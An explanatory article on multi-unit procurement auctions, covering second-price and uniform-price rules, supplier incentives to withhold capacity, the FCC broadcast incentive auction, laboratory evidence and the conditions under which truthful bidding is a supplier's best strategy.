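# Multi-unit procurement auctions: dividing an order among suppliers who hold several units, and paying them so that truthful bids are best

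## What a multi-unit procurement auction is and what a buyer asks of it

In a procurement auction, or reverse auction, several suppliers compete for one buyer's order, which pushes the price down instead of up. In a multi-unit procurement auction, the buyer wants multiple identical units and each supplier can provide more than one, so the buyer must decide how many to take from each supplier and what to pay. *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (Bhat, Jain and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a hospital that buys a large quantity of one generic drug from manufacturers with different production costs and limited output. Electricity markets, in which generators offer power at various prices, are another example.

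People have bought from the lowest bidder for as long as there have been written records, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), a survey that accompanied the economics prize for Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson. The theory is much more recent and starts from the fact that a supplier knows its own costs and the buyer does not, so the buyer must rely on what suppliers choose to tell it.

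A supplier's marginal cost is what one further unit costs it to provide, and its capacity is the largest number of units it can deliver. The allocation is the number of units the buyer takes from each supplier. A mechanism is a pair of rules, announced by the buyer beforehand, that turn bids into an allocation and payments. *Truthful Multi-unit Procurements with Budgets* (Chan and Chen, 2014) presents the simplest version, in which supplier *i* can deliver up to *n<sub>i</sub>* units at a constant cost of *c<sub>i</sub>* each. If the buyer takes *a<sub>i</sub>* units and pays *P<sub>i</sub>* in total, the supplier's profit is *P<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*. If successive units cost different amounts, the sum of the marginal costs of the first *a<sub>i</sub>* units replaces *a<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*.

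### The second-price rule for a single unit

Suppose the buyer wants only one unit, which would cost supplier A 10 to provide, supplier B 12 and supplier C 18. Each supplier submits a sealed bid. The lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, A wins, receives 12 and makes a profit of 2.

A cannot do better than this. Any bid below 12 wins and is paid 12, and any bid above 12 loses the order to B. The losers cannot do better either. B could win only by bidding below 10, and would then receive 10 for something that costs it 12. C would lose 8 in the same way. The argument holds for any numbers. Let *p* be the lowest bid among a supplier's rivals and *c* the supplier's own cost. The supplier's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it receives, so it earns *p* − *c* if it bids below *p* and nothing if it bids above. It therefore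 wants to win exactly when *p* is greater than *c*, and a bid of *c* wins in exactly those cases.

The economist William Vickrey made this argument in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) for auctions in which the highest bidder buys, and proposed the same second-price rule for contracts that go to the lowest bidder. He compared it with the usual practice of paying the winner its own bid. Under that practice, A would like to bid just under B's bid of 12, but has to guess what B will bid while B is guessing too. If A bids 13, hoping B will bid more, and B bids 12.50, the order goes to the supplier with the higher cost. Vickrey also considered the guesswork itself wasteful, since under the second-price rule a bidder only has to work out what the contract is worth to itself.

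An open auction, in which the price falls until only one supplier remains, gives the same result in theory as a sealed second-price auction, because each supplier does best to stay in until the price reaches its cost. In laboratory experiments that the Academy cites, subjects found the best strategy more readily in the open auction than in the sealed one.

The rule also works for an order of several units, provided that each supplier has only one to sell. If the buyer wants two units from the same three suppliers, it buys from A and B and pays each 18, the lowest bid it rejected. Neither A nor B can change that price by changing its own bid. Vickrey recommended this price for sales of many identical items, but warned that the result holds only if each bidder deals in a single unit.

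### Truthful, individually rational and efficient

A mechanism is truthful if every supplier earns at least as much by stating its true cost as by stating any false one, whatever its true cost and whatever the others bid (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026, *From Welfare to Utility*). Much of the literature calls such a mechanism strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible. The second-price rule for a single unit is truthful.

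Some mechanisms are truthful in a weaker sense, called Bayesian truthful, which means that stating the true cost is best for a supplier on average if the other suppliers bid truthfully. The average is over the costs the others might have, so the condition makes sense only if the suppliers share a belief about how likely each cost is.

A small example shows how much the two conditions differ. Two suppliers compete for one unit, and everyone believes that each supplier's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. The lower bid wins, but the buyer pays the winner the midpoint between its own bid and 20, which is the average of the rival costs that such a bid would beat. A supplier whose cost is 10 wins half the time if it bids 10, with a profit of 5, for an average of 2.5. If it bids 14, it earns 7 when it wins but wins only 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 2.1. If it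 bids 6, it wins 70 per cent of the time with a profit of 3, which also averages 2.1. Bidding its true cost is best on average. But if the supplier learned that its rival had bid 19, it would do better to bid 18, receive 19 and earn 9 instead of 5. Under the second-price rule, learning the rival's bid would not help it, because the buyer would pay it 19 for any winning bid. *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* (Gujar and Narahari, 2009) describes the Bayesian condition as much the weaker of the two.

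Suppliers must also be willing to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if a supplier who bids truthfully never loses by taking part. In the strict version, the payment covers the supplier's cost in every possible outcome, as it does under the second-price rule. Gujar and Narahari use a looser version, in which a supplier who knows its own cost but not the other bids expects not to lose on average. The looser version is suitable when a supplier commits itself before the result is known, but a supplier who can still withdraw afterwards needs the strict one.

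An allocation is efficient if it fills the order at the lowest total cost to the suppliers, regardless of how much the buyer pays them. Truthful bids matter in practice because the buyer sees bids but not costs, and choosing the lowest bids gives an efficient allocation only if bids rank the units in the same order as costs do.

### Three things a buyer may want

A buyer may aim for efficiency, meaning the least total cost. This suits a public body, for which a payment above cost is partly a transfer from one citizen to another. It can also suit a private buyer. Eden and colleagues suggest that a buyer may look after the whole system, including the suppliers, so that they stay in business and remain available. VCG payments give each supplier what the others would charge to replace its units, which makes truthful bidding compatible with this aim. Bhat and colleagues point out that these payments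 do not necessarily give the buyer the best deal.

Another buyer wants to minimise its expected total payment. Gujar and Narahari design their auction to have the lowest expected total payment of any mechanism that is Bayesian truthful and individually rational. The payment depends on suppliers' costs, which the buyer does not know, so the buyer needs a probability distribution of those costs to calculate the expected payment.

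The purchases that minimize the buyer's expected payment can differ from those that minimize total cost. Suppose a single supplier's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, and the buyer can always get the unit elsewhere for 20. To be sure of using the supplier whenever it is cheaper, the buyer must offer 20, and it pays 20 every time. If it offers 10 instead, the supplier accepts half the time and the buyer uses the outside source the other half, so the average payment is 15. But whenever the supplier's cost is between 10 and 20, the buyer takes the more expensive unit, which raises total cost. A government has reason to care about both its payment and the total cost. The Academy reports estimates that raising a dollar of tax costs society a further 17 to 56 cents in distortions, so overpayment by a public buyer imposes a cost on society as well as transferring money to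 the supplier.

The remaining aim is to get the most value within a fixed budget. The quantity is not fixed; the buyer assigns a value to each possible allocation and wants the best one it can afford. The budget limits payments, which are usually larger than costs. With costs of 10, 12 and 18 and a budget of 11, the buyer could cover A's cost of 10, but the second-price rule would require it to pay 12. A mechanism is budget-feasible if it is truthful and individually rational and its total payments stay within the budget. Eden and colleagues distinguish a hard budget, which payments may not exceed under any set of costs, from a soft budget, which payments may sometimes exceed as long as their average stays within it.

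Most work on budgets assumes that the buyer has no other use for the money. Eden and colleagues dispute this, since many buyers can spend what is left over on something else. They study two further aims under a budget, maximising value minus payments and maximising value minus the suppliers' costs. When the buyer must have a fixed number of identical units, the value is the same however the buyer divides the order, so the first aim reduces to minimising payments and the second to minimising total cost.

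### An order for five units

A single example can carry most of the theory. The buyer needs five identical units, and each of three suppliers can deliver up to four, at these marginal costs:

| Supplier | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 22 | 31 |
| C | 18 | 24 | 26 | 35 |

No supplier can fill the order alone, but any two of them can. The cheapest division uses the five lowest-cost units of the twelve: 10 from A, 12 from B, 14 from A, 16 from B and 18 from C. The buyer thus takes two units from A, two from B and one from C. These units cost A 24, B 28 and C 18 to produce, for a total of 70. The sixth-cheapest unit is A's third, at 20, so the next-cheapest division takes three units from A, two from B and none from C, and costs 72.

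Taking the cheapest units one at a time works here because each supplier's marginal costs rise, so the buyer never wants a supplier's third unit without having taken the second. The 70 is the cost of production, and the payment rule determines how much the buyer pays on top of it.

### What changes when suppliers hold several units

In the single-unit auction a supplier either gets the order or does not. In the example A sells two of its four units, and it chooses a price for each of the four separately. It could bid honestly for its first two units and inflate the third, or misstate all four by different amounts. Chan and Chen observe that a seller of several units has more ways to depart from the truth, so it is harder to give that seller a reason to be honest. The buyer also has more to find out, because A's costs are described by four numbers, whereas in Chan and Chen's model one number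 describes a supplier's costs however many units it holds. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, allow a supplier's cost to depend in almost any way on which items it sells. They note that earlier work on budgets dealt almost entirely with suppliers that each have one private number.

A supplier's losing offer can also set the price of its winning units. If all three suppliers bid truthfully, the lowest rejected offer is 20, for A's third unit. If the buyer paid that price for every unit, as it safely could when each supplier had only one, A's bid for a unit it does not sell would determine what it earns on the two it does. A can respond with supply reduction, which means withholding units, or overstating the cost of some, to raise the price of the rest. Vickrey wrote that a bidder for two units is not the same as two bidders for one unit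 each, because joining them creates "a built-in collusion and community of interest". In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) attribute the failure of the classic single-item results on efficiency and revenue to this link between one unit's bid and another unit's price.

Finally, a supplier can misstate its quantity as well as its costs. A might declare that it can deliver only two units. *Profit Maximizing Prior-free Multi-unit Procurement Auctions with Capacitated Sellers* (2015) considers three cases of increasing difficulty, in which suppliers have one unit each, have larger capacities that everyone knows, or have capacities that only they know. If a supplier promises too much and fails to deliver, the buyer can penalise it or refuse to deal with it again, but the buyer cannot detect a supplier that promises too little. Gujar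 and Narahari give a case in which a supplier able to deliver 500 units earns more by declaring 490, because the small shortage raises the price of everything it sells. The scope for understating capacity varies by market. Chan and Chen suggest, for instance, that quantities are often public in the car trade and easier to hide where sellers are in the stronger position. In electricity, a survey by Pär Holmberg and David Newbery that the Academy cites found that markups are typically small when spare capacity is plentiful and far larger when capacity runs short.

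## Why paying one price per unit rewards suppliers for holding back

In a uniform-price auction, the buyer pays the same price for every unit it buys, usually the lowest rejected offer. In the five-unit order, that is A's offer of 20 for its third unit, so the buyer pays 100 for units that cost 70 to produce. A receives 40 for two units that cost it 24, a profit of 16. B earns 12 and C earns 2.

Now suppose A asks 30 for its third unit. It still sells its first two, but the lowest rejected offer is now B's third unit at 22. The buyer pays 110 and A's profit rises to 20. A risks nothing, since it was not going to sell the third unit anyway. It could get the same result by declaring that it can deliver only two. B and C each gain 2 per unit sold without changing their offers.

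That misstatement moves money from the buyer to the suppliers without changing the allocation. With an order for six units, supply reduction also raises the cost of production. If everyone is truthful, A sells three units at 22 and earns 66 − 44 = 22. If A withholds its third unit, the buyer takes B's third unit instead, and the price rises to 24, the cost of C's second. A then sells two units and earns 48 − 24 = 24. It gives up a profit of 2 on one unit and gains 2 on each of the other two. The buyer pays 144 instead of 132, and production costs 92 instead of 90 because a unit costing 22 replaces one costing 20. In general, withholding is profitable when the rise in price, multiplied by the number of units the supplier still sells, exceeds the profit it gives up on the units it withholds.

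The other suppliers can do the same. Suppose the buyer in the five-unit order will pay at most 40 per unit. If every supplier bids its true cost for the units it expects to sell and 40 for the rest, the price is 40 and the buyer pays 200. No supplier can gain by changing its bids alone. To sell a third unit, A would have to undercut C's offer of 18, which would lower the price of all A's units to 18 and cut its profit from 56 to 10. The suppliers can keep the price at 40 without an agreement, but each must have a good idea of how many units it can expect to sell.

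### Hidden capacity

In an example from Gujar and Narahari, a buyer wants 1,000 units. Three suppliers can each provide 500 units, at unit costs of 6, 8 and 10, and a fourth can provide 800 at a unit cost of 12. The buyer fills the order from the cheapest suppliers and pays the same price for every unit, which is the unit cost of the cheapest supplier that sells nothing. If all the suppliers are truthful, those with costs of 6 and 8 sell 500 units each, and the price is 10. If the cheapest supplier declares only 490 units, the buyer needs ten from the supplier with a cost of 10. The price then rises to 12, because the only supplier that sells nothing is the one with a cost of 12.

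| | Declares 500 | Declares 490 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 10 | 12 |
| Payment to the cheapest supplier | 5,000 | 5,880 |
| Its production cost | 3,000 | 2,940 |
| Its profit | 2,000 | 2,940 |
| Buyer's total payment | 10,000 | 12,000 |

The supplier raises its profit by 47 per cent by hiding 2 per cent of its capacity. This result depends on how Gujar and Narahari define the price. If the buyer instead paid the lowest rejected offer for a unit, the price would stay at 10, because the supplier with a cost of 10 would still have 490 unsold units, and the cheapest supplier's profit would fall to 1,960. That definition removes the gain in this example, but A's gain in the order for five units arises under the same definition.

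### The general theory

Most of the theory concerns the opposite kind of auction, in which a seller offers many units and each bidder wants several. Bidders hold back by asking for fewer units than they want, which economists call demand reduction. Wilson (1979), in *Auctions of Shares*, did the founding work on auctions of a good that can be divided into shares of any size, and found that they have many equilibria, meaning sets of bids in which no bidder would gain by changing only their own. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) let each bidder buy up to two whole units and showed that bidders set the lower of their two bids below what the second unit is worth to them.

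The smallest example in Ausubel and colleagues, adapted here to procurement, shows how extreme holding back can be. A buyer needs two units and will pay at most 100 for each. Each of two suppliers can provide two units at a constant cost *c* per unit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A supplier does best to offer its first unit at its true cost, because that offer sets the price only when the supplier sells nothing.

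Raising the second offer, *b*, involves a trade-off. Suppose the rival offers its first unit at its true cost and its second at 100. If the supplier raises *b* slightly, it receives more for its first unit whenever the rival's cost is below *b*, which happens with probability *b*/100. But it loses the sale of its second unit, and a profit of *b* − *c*, if the rival's cost lies between the old offer and the new one. The net gain per unit increase in *b* is *b*/100 − (*b* − *c*)/100, or *c*/100. This is positive whatever *b* is, so the supplier should keep raising its second offer until it reaches 100. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so each sells one unit at 100 and the buyer pays 200. If both had been truthful, the cheaper supplier would have sold both units, the buyer would have paid 133 on average, and the average production cost would have been 67 instead of 100.

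Truthful bidding is also an equilibrium in this example, but only because the example is symmetric. For bidders with constant values per unit, Ausubel and colleagues prove that a uniform-price auction can have an efficient equilibrium only if all capacities are equal and the total quantity is a whole multiple of that capacity. In the two-bidder example, truthful bidding stops being an equilibrium once a bidder values its second unit less than its first. In procurement, the same happens when a supplier's second unit costs more to produce than its first.

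A further model gives the size of the overstatement. Suppose each of *I* suppliers has a marginal cost that rises by *ρ* with every further unit. Let *μ* be the amount by which the price rises if one supplier withholds a unit. A supplier's best markup on its *q*-th unit is *μq*, because a higher price applies to all *q* units. Each supplier's offers therefore rise by *ρ* + *μ* per unit. If one supplier withholds a unit, the other *I* − 1 suppliers replace it between them, which raises the price by (*ρ* + *μ*)/(*I* − 1). This increase is *μ* by definition, so *μ* = *ρ*/(*I* − 2), and offers rise (*I* − 1)/(*I* − 2) times as fast as costs. That is twice as fast with three suppliers, 1.5 times with four, 1.125 times with ten and about 1.02 times with fifty. With two suppliers, the model has no equilibrium of this kind.

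The incentive to hold back is strong when a supplier sells many units, has few rivals, and would be much more expensive to replace. It weakens as suppliers become small relative to the order, and a supplier with a single unit has none. Because markups grow with quantity, a large supplier sometimes loses a sale to a small one with higher costs. Ausubel and colleagues see this as partly an advantage of uniform pricing, because it leaves room for small firms and may attract new ones. When the US Treasury moved some of its debt auctions to a uniform price, the share bought by the five largest firms fell by 10 percentage points. Ausubel and colleagues also value the rule's simplicity and the fact that everyone gets the same price. To remove the incentive altogether, a buyer has to calculate each supplier's payment from the other suppliers' offers alone.

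### Laboratory evidence

Engelmann and Grimm (2007), in *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions*, tested the two-bidder, two-unit case with students, who bought units worth between 0 and 100 to them. Each pair played ten auctions together under one of five sets of rules. In the open version of the uniform-price auction, the price rose from zero until only two bids remained. Bidders cut their demand to one unit at a price of zero 33 times, and they did so more often with practice (12 times in the first five auctions and 21 in the last five). Three of the ten pairs did this almost every time. In the sealed version, there were only nine such bids, all from one person. The open format makes coordination easier because one bidder can give up a unit immediately and wait for the other to follow.

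Holding back reduced efficiency. In the open uniform-price auction, 74 per cent of units went to the bidder who valued them more, compared with 81 per cent in the sealed version and 82 to 84 per cent under the other three sets of rules. One of these was an open auction in which a bidder who withdraws early on one unit cannot lower the price of the other. Some bidders tried to hold back there too, but gave up after a few rounds when it did not raise their profits. The students met the same opponent ten times, which makes tacit cooperation easier than in a single purchase. Even so, most pairs in the uniform-price auctions did not settle on the most profitable equilibrium, which shows that many inexperienced bidders miss the profit that, in theory, they could make by holding back.

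Other experiments make repeated play a less likely explanation. John Kagel and Dan Levin matched human bidders against computer bidders that wanted one unit each, and Ausubel and colleagues report that the humans still held back substantially in both open and sealed auctions. They also cite field auctions of sports cards, in which demand reduction shrank but did not disappear when more bidders took part. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) found significantly less demand reduction with more bidders or more units.

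### Electricity and spectrum markets

Most wholesale electricity markets run a uniform-price auction every day, and generators usually own many units of capacity. Ausubel and colleagues cite Catherine Wolfram's 1998 study of the early British market, which found strong evidence of supply reduction. In California, spending on wholesale power rose from $2 billion in summer 1999 to $9 billion in summer 2000. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed more than half of the increase to market power, meaning the generators' ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Electricity buyers cannot easily buy less when the price rises, so withholding a little capacity can raise the price a lot. In 2001, Britain replaced the uniform price with a rule that pays generators their own bids. California considered the same change and rejected it.

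Bidders in radio spectrum auctions have learned to hold back. In Germany in 1999, the two main bidders divided ten blocks equally in two rounds, one to propose the split and one to accept it. In another German auction in 2000, Deutsche Telekom bid for a third block for about 40 rounds before settling for two, and paid about $2 billion more than it would have if it had stopped earlier. Three months later, mostly the same companies bid in Austria. All but one cut their demand at the first opportunity, and prices ended only 15 per cent above the low starting level.

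### The US broadcast incentive auction

In an auction held in 2016 and 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, paid $10.1 billion to buy back licences from 175 television stations and sold the freed spectrum to mobile phone companies for $19.6 billion. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of supply reduction in a procurement auction, examines what happened when one firm owned several stations.

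The FCC bought the licences through a descending-clock auction, starting with a high base price and lowering it in rounds. Each station's price was the base price multiplied by its "broadcast volume", a score based on the population it reached and the number of other stations it would interfere with. A station could withdraw at any point and stay on the air, and the FCC had to find it a channel in the smaller band left for television. After each withdrawal, software checked whether every remaining station could still have a channel. If one could not, the FCC froze its price and bought its licence at that price.

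Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal's theory of this auction assumes that each bidder has one licence to sell. Such a bidder should stay in until the price falls to the value of its station as a business, whatever the others do. Doraszelski and colleagues use an example with three stations to show why this argument fails for an owner of two. Firm 1 owns stations worth 100 and 300, and firm 2 owns one worth 500. All three have the same broadcast volume, and only one can stay on the air. The price starts at 900. If everyone is truthful, firm 2 withdraws at 500 and the FCC buys both of firm 1's stations at that price, paying 1,000 in total. Firm 1's profit is 600. If firm 1 instead withdraws the station worth 300 at the start, that station takes the only channel and the FCC must buy the other two at 900 each, paying 1,800. Firm 1's profit rises to 800, and firm 2 makes 400 instead of nothing. The stations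 that go off the air are worth 600 in total instead of 400.

The 1,670 stations in the study had 482 owners, and in 124 of 202 local markets at least one firm held two or more. Three private equity firms had bought 48 stations before the auction for at least $380 million. They sold 19 to the FCC, mostly at large profits, and soon sold another 26 to other buyers at an overall loss. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary by the same researchers, argues that one firm's return of 509 per cent would have been impossible without highly strategic bidding. The resales fit that explanation, but a speculator who overpaid for stations the FCC did not need could have made similar losses, and one of the three firms lost money overall.

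To estimate the cost to the FCC, Doraszelski and colleagues valued every station using advertising revenue, industry accounts and the prices of past station sales. They set each station's value at the value of its cash flow or of its licence and tower alone, whichever was higher. To allow for uncertainty, they drew 100 sets of values and simulated two versions of the auction on each. In one, every station bid truthfully. In the other, a firm with several stations in the same market could either bid truthfully for each station or withhold it from the start. They searched for all the equilibria, which took more than five million simulated auctions for each target they studied.

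| Spectrum to be cleared | Payments if all are truthful | Payments with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz (the FCC's first target) | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz (the final result) | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

The effect is larger for the higher target because the FCC must then buy stations whose values rise steeply from one to the next. Owners needed to withhold only about 30 to 40 stations nationwide to produce these increases, and firms with a single station gained almost as much as those with several. In one simulated Philadelphia auction, the private equity firm NRJ gave up a profit of $41 million on a small station and gained $52 million on a larger one. Total payments in that market rose from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion.

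Doraszelski and colleagues propose a restriction that would remove 71 to 89 per cent of the increase. An owner that withholds a station would also have to withhold any station it owns with a higher broadcast volume. Withholding is most profitable when a firm keeps back a minor station and sells a major one at the higher price, which the restriction prevents. They leave open whether the restriction would be lawful. A second proposal is to tolerate slightly more interference, so that stations could replace one another more easily. In simulations of the Philadelphia market, this lowered both payments and the gain from withholding.

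The percentages come from comparing two simulations, and neither comes close to the actual payments. The model predicts $2.8 billion for the final target, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Part of the gap arises because the researchers assumed that every eligible station took part, when only 54 per cent did. With actual participation, the prediction rises to $4.8 billion and the increase from withholding falls from 13.5 to 9.8 per cent. The model also leaves out strategies that span several markets, and including them would probably make the effect larger. Its values for individual stations can be far off. It valued one Los Angeles station at $3.3 billion, but the owner withdrew it at $205 million.

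Withholding may also have reduced the amount of spectrum sold, according to Microeconomic Insights, but a large reduction is doubtful according to the full study. At the last target the FCC abandoned, stations were asking for $40.3 billion and phone companies were offering $19.7 billion, a gap that withholding alone does not easily explain.

### Signs of supply reduction in bids

To detect supply reduction, a buyer can first look at how each supplier's offers rise from unit to unit. A supplier that is holding back offers its first units close to cost and marks up later ones more and more, especially if it is large. Rising marginal costs produce the same pattern, so the buyer needs to compare the offers with those of a small supplier with similar equipment, or with the same supplier's offers when it had less to sell. Steep offers alone are weak evidence, since Engelmann and Grimm found the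 widest gaps between a bidder's two bids in the auction where winners paid their own bids, although theory predicted no gap there.

The buyer can also check whose rejected offer sets the price. If one supplier's rejected offer sets it repeatedly while that supplier sells other units, as A's does in the order for five, that supplier has the most to gain from a small change in its bids, though the pattern can also occur when bids are honest. In the simulations by Doraszelski and colleagues, the private equity firms owned 3 per cent of the stations and set the price for almost 10 per cent of those the FCC bought.

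Declared capacity is easier to check because the buyer can compare it with past deliveries. A shortfall is more suspicious if it appears mainly when total capacity is tight. In an open auction, a supplier that withdraws some of its units early, at a price far above any plausible cost, may be inviting its rivals to do the same. The buyer can also track the withdrawn units after the auction. If the supplier soon sells them elsewhere for less than the auction price, high costs do not explain why it held them back.

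## What suppliers may state in their bids, and what truthfulness then requires

Truthful bidding is best for a supplier only if its own bid cannot set its price. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, calls the general rule the taxation principle. The other suppliers' bids must determine a list of total payments, one for each quantity the supplier might sell. If two of the supplier's possible bids sold the same quantity for different payments, it would submit the better-paid one, truthful or not. The buyer must then use the supplier's bid to choose the quantity that is most profitable for it at those payments. Otherwise, the supplier would submit a different bid to get that quantity.

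The bid format determines how much the buyer knows when it chooses suppliers. A single number is easy to state and to check for truthfulness, but it describes few suppliers well. Richer formats describe more suppliers well but also give them more ways to lie.

### One cost per unit, known capacity

In the simplest format, the supplier states one cost per unit, and the buyer already knows the supplier's capacity. This suits a supplier whose units all cost about the same. Supplier A in the five-unit order has marginal costs of 10, 14, 20 and 30, so it has no single truthful cost to state. Its average cost per unit is 10 if it sells one unit and 18.5 if it sells four, so A would have to guess how many units it will sell.

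A supplier with a constant cost can lie only by stating a number that is too high or too low. Two requirements together remove the incentive to do so. The allocation must be monotone, meaning that a supplier who states a lower cost never sells fewer units, and the payment must follow a particular formula. Amanatidis, Klumper and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Allocations in Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, give it for a supplier that states a cost of *b* and sells *x*(*b*) units:

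payment = *b* · *x*(*b*) + ∫<sub>*b*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *x*(*z*) d*z*

The first term covers the supplier's stated cost. The integral adds up the units the supplier would still have sold at every higher stated cost, and it equals the supplier's profit if its bid is true.

Suppose that, given the other bids, a supplier sells three units if it states a cost of at most 10, two if it states up to 14, and one if it states up to 20. If it states 8, the first term is 24, for three units at 8. The supplier would still sell three units at stated costs between 8 and 10, which adds 6, two units between 10 and 14, which adds 8, and one unit between 14 and 20, which adds 6, so the payment is 44. Adding the threshold payments of 10, 14 and 20 gives the same total more quickly. These are the highest stated costs at which the supplier would still have sold its third, second and first units. Chan and Chen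 calculate payments this way, with a separate threshold for each unit.

| Stated cost | Units sold | Payment | Profit if the true cost is 8 | Profit if the true cost is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 3 | 44 | 20 | 8 |
| Above 10, up to 14 | 2 | 34 | 18 | 10 |
| Above 14, up to 20 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Above 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit works like a small second-price auction. If the supplier's true cost is 8, it earns 20 by stating 8, 18 by stating 12, and 12 by stating 15. When it states 12, it misses the sale of a third unit that would have brought in 10 and cost 8. If its true cost is 12 and it states 9, it sells a third unit for 10 and loses 2 on it.

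With other payments for the same allocation, suppliers can gain by misstating their costs. If the buyer paid the supplier its own bid, a supplier with a cost of 8 would earn nothing by stating 8 but would earn 12 by stating 14. If the buyer paid 20 for every unit, a supplier with a cost of 15 would earn 5 by telling the truth and 15 by stating 10.

No payments can make an allocation truthful if it is not monotone. Suppose a supplier sells one unit if it states a cost of 8 per unit, and two if it states 12. A supplier whose true cost is 12 will sell the second unit only if that unit adds at least 12 to its payment. But then a supplier whose true cost is 8 gains at least 4 by stating 12. A buyer can easily break monotonicity accidentally, for example by rejecting bids that look suspiciously low, which gives a supplier with exceptionally low costs a reason to overstate them.

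The formula also requires that a supplier sell nothing once its stated cost is high enough, because otherwise the integral is infinite. Minooei and Swamy (2012), in *Truthful Mechanism Design for Multidimensional Covering Problems*, therefore assume that the buyer can always fill its order without any one supplier. If it cannot, the supplier it needs can raise its stated cost without limit and still sell. Such a buyer can announce a maximum price in advance, provided it is really willing to go without the units.

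### Private cost and private capacity

If the buyer does not know capacities, each supplier states a cost per unit and a maximum quantity. It can now lie about either or both. Gujar and Narahari give the exact conditions under which truth is best on average, extending a result by Garud Iyengar and Anuj Kumar for purchases of a single product. Let *X*(*c*, *q*) be the number of units a supplier expects to sell if it states a cost of *c* and a capacity of *q*. Let *S*(*c*, *q*) be its expected payment minus *c* · *X*(*c*, *q*), which is its expected profit if *c* is its true cost. An auction is Bayesian truthful, and no supplier expects to lose by taking part, exactly when:

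- for every stated capacity, *X*(*c*, *q*) never rises as *c* rises;
- *S*(*c*, *q*) equals its value at the highest possible cost plus the integral of *X*(*t*, *q*) over all costs *t* from *c* up to that highest cost;
- *S*(*c*, *q*) is never negative and never falls as *q* rises.

The conditions on cost are the same monotone allocation and payment formula as before, averaged over the other suppliers' bids. They make it best for a supplier to state its true cost, whatever capacity it states. The remaining condition ensures that a supplier stating its true cost cannot gain by hiding capacity. Checking the two lies in turn is enough because capacity limits how much a supplier can deliver but does not change what each unit costs.

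The uniform price in the hidden-capacity example fails the capacity condition because the lowest-cost supplier earned more by declaring less capacity. With threshold payments, that supplier would sell everything it declared at any stated cost up to 10 and nothing above. It would therefore earn 4 on each unit, and hiding ten units would reduce its profit by 40. Under threshold payments, the condition holds whenever declaring more capacity never reduces the quantity a supplier sells at any stated cost. Reserving part of the order for small firms can violate the condition, because a large supplier may then sell more by understating its capacity to qualify as small.

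These conditions compare the true capacity only with smaller ones, because Gujar and Narahari assume that the penalty for failing to deliver deters suppliers from overstating it. In their example, if the supplier able to make 500 units declared 1,000, it would win the whole order, but the price would fall from 10 to 8. If it declared 600, the price would stay at 10 and it could collect 5,000 for the 500 units it delivered, so only the penalty discourages that bid. The assumption is reasonable for goods that the buyer counts on arrival, but less safe for standby capacity, which the buyer may never use.

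Bidding truthfully is a supplier's best choice whatever the others bid, not just on average, if the allocation meets the conditions for every set of rival bids and the buyer applies the payment formula to each set separately. Gujar and Narahari's auction does this when a supplier's virtual cost (its cost plus an allowance for the profit the buyer must leave it) does not fall as its cost rises and does not increase with its capacity.

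### A full schedule of marginal costs

A supplier can instead state a cost for each successive unit. It then need not declare a capacity, because it can state a prohibitive cost for any unit it cannot make. Neogi and colleagues use the same device for suppliers that privately know which items they can provide. The stated costs can rise with each unit, as in the five-unit order, or begin with an expensive first unit followed by cheap ones. For large orders, Nisan describes a shorthand that lists only the quantities at which the marginal cost changes. For example, a supplier might state 12 per unit for the first 500 units and 15 for the next 300.

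A supplier who bids a schedule of unit costs can overstate the cost of one unit and understate that of another. Often neither of two schedules is lower for every unit, so a monotone allocation needs a new definition. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, compare only the units that differ between the two outcomes. In procurement, their condition means that if a supplier sells more units with one schedule than with another, the stated costs of the extra units must together be no higher in the schedule that wins the larger sale.

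Suppose a supplier sells two units if it states marginal costs of 10 and 14, but only one if it states 6 and 12. The buyer must pay some extra amount for the second unit. A supplier whose costs are 10 and 14 will be willing to sell that unit only if the extra amount is at least 14. A supplier whose costs are 6 and 12 will be willing to sell just one unit only if the extra amount is at most 12. No amount satisfies both conditions, so one of these suppliers will lie. If the buyer instead took the second unit at a stated cost of 12 and refused it at 14, neither supplier would gain by lying as long as the extra amount was between 12 and 14.

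Sometimes an allocation passes this test for every pair of schedules and still has no truthful payments. An example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, restated for a supplier with two units, has three possible schedules:

| Cost of first unit | Cost of second unit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 2 |
| 25 | 60 | 1 |
| 35 | 40 | 0 |

The second unit costs 55 when the supplier sells two and 60 when it sells one. The first costs 25 when the supplier sells one and 35 when it sells none. Both together cost 70 when it sells two and 75 when it sells none. Each pair of rows passes the test. But the payment for one unit must be at least 25, and the second must add at least 55, so the payment for two must be at least 80. A supplier with the costs in the last row could make both for 75, so it would gain by claiming the costs in the first row.

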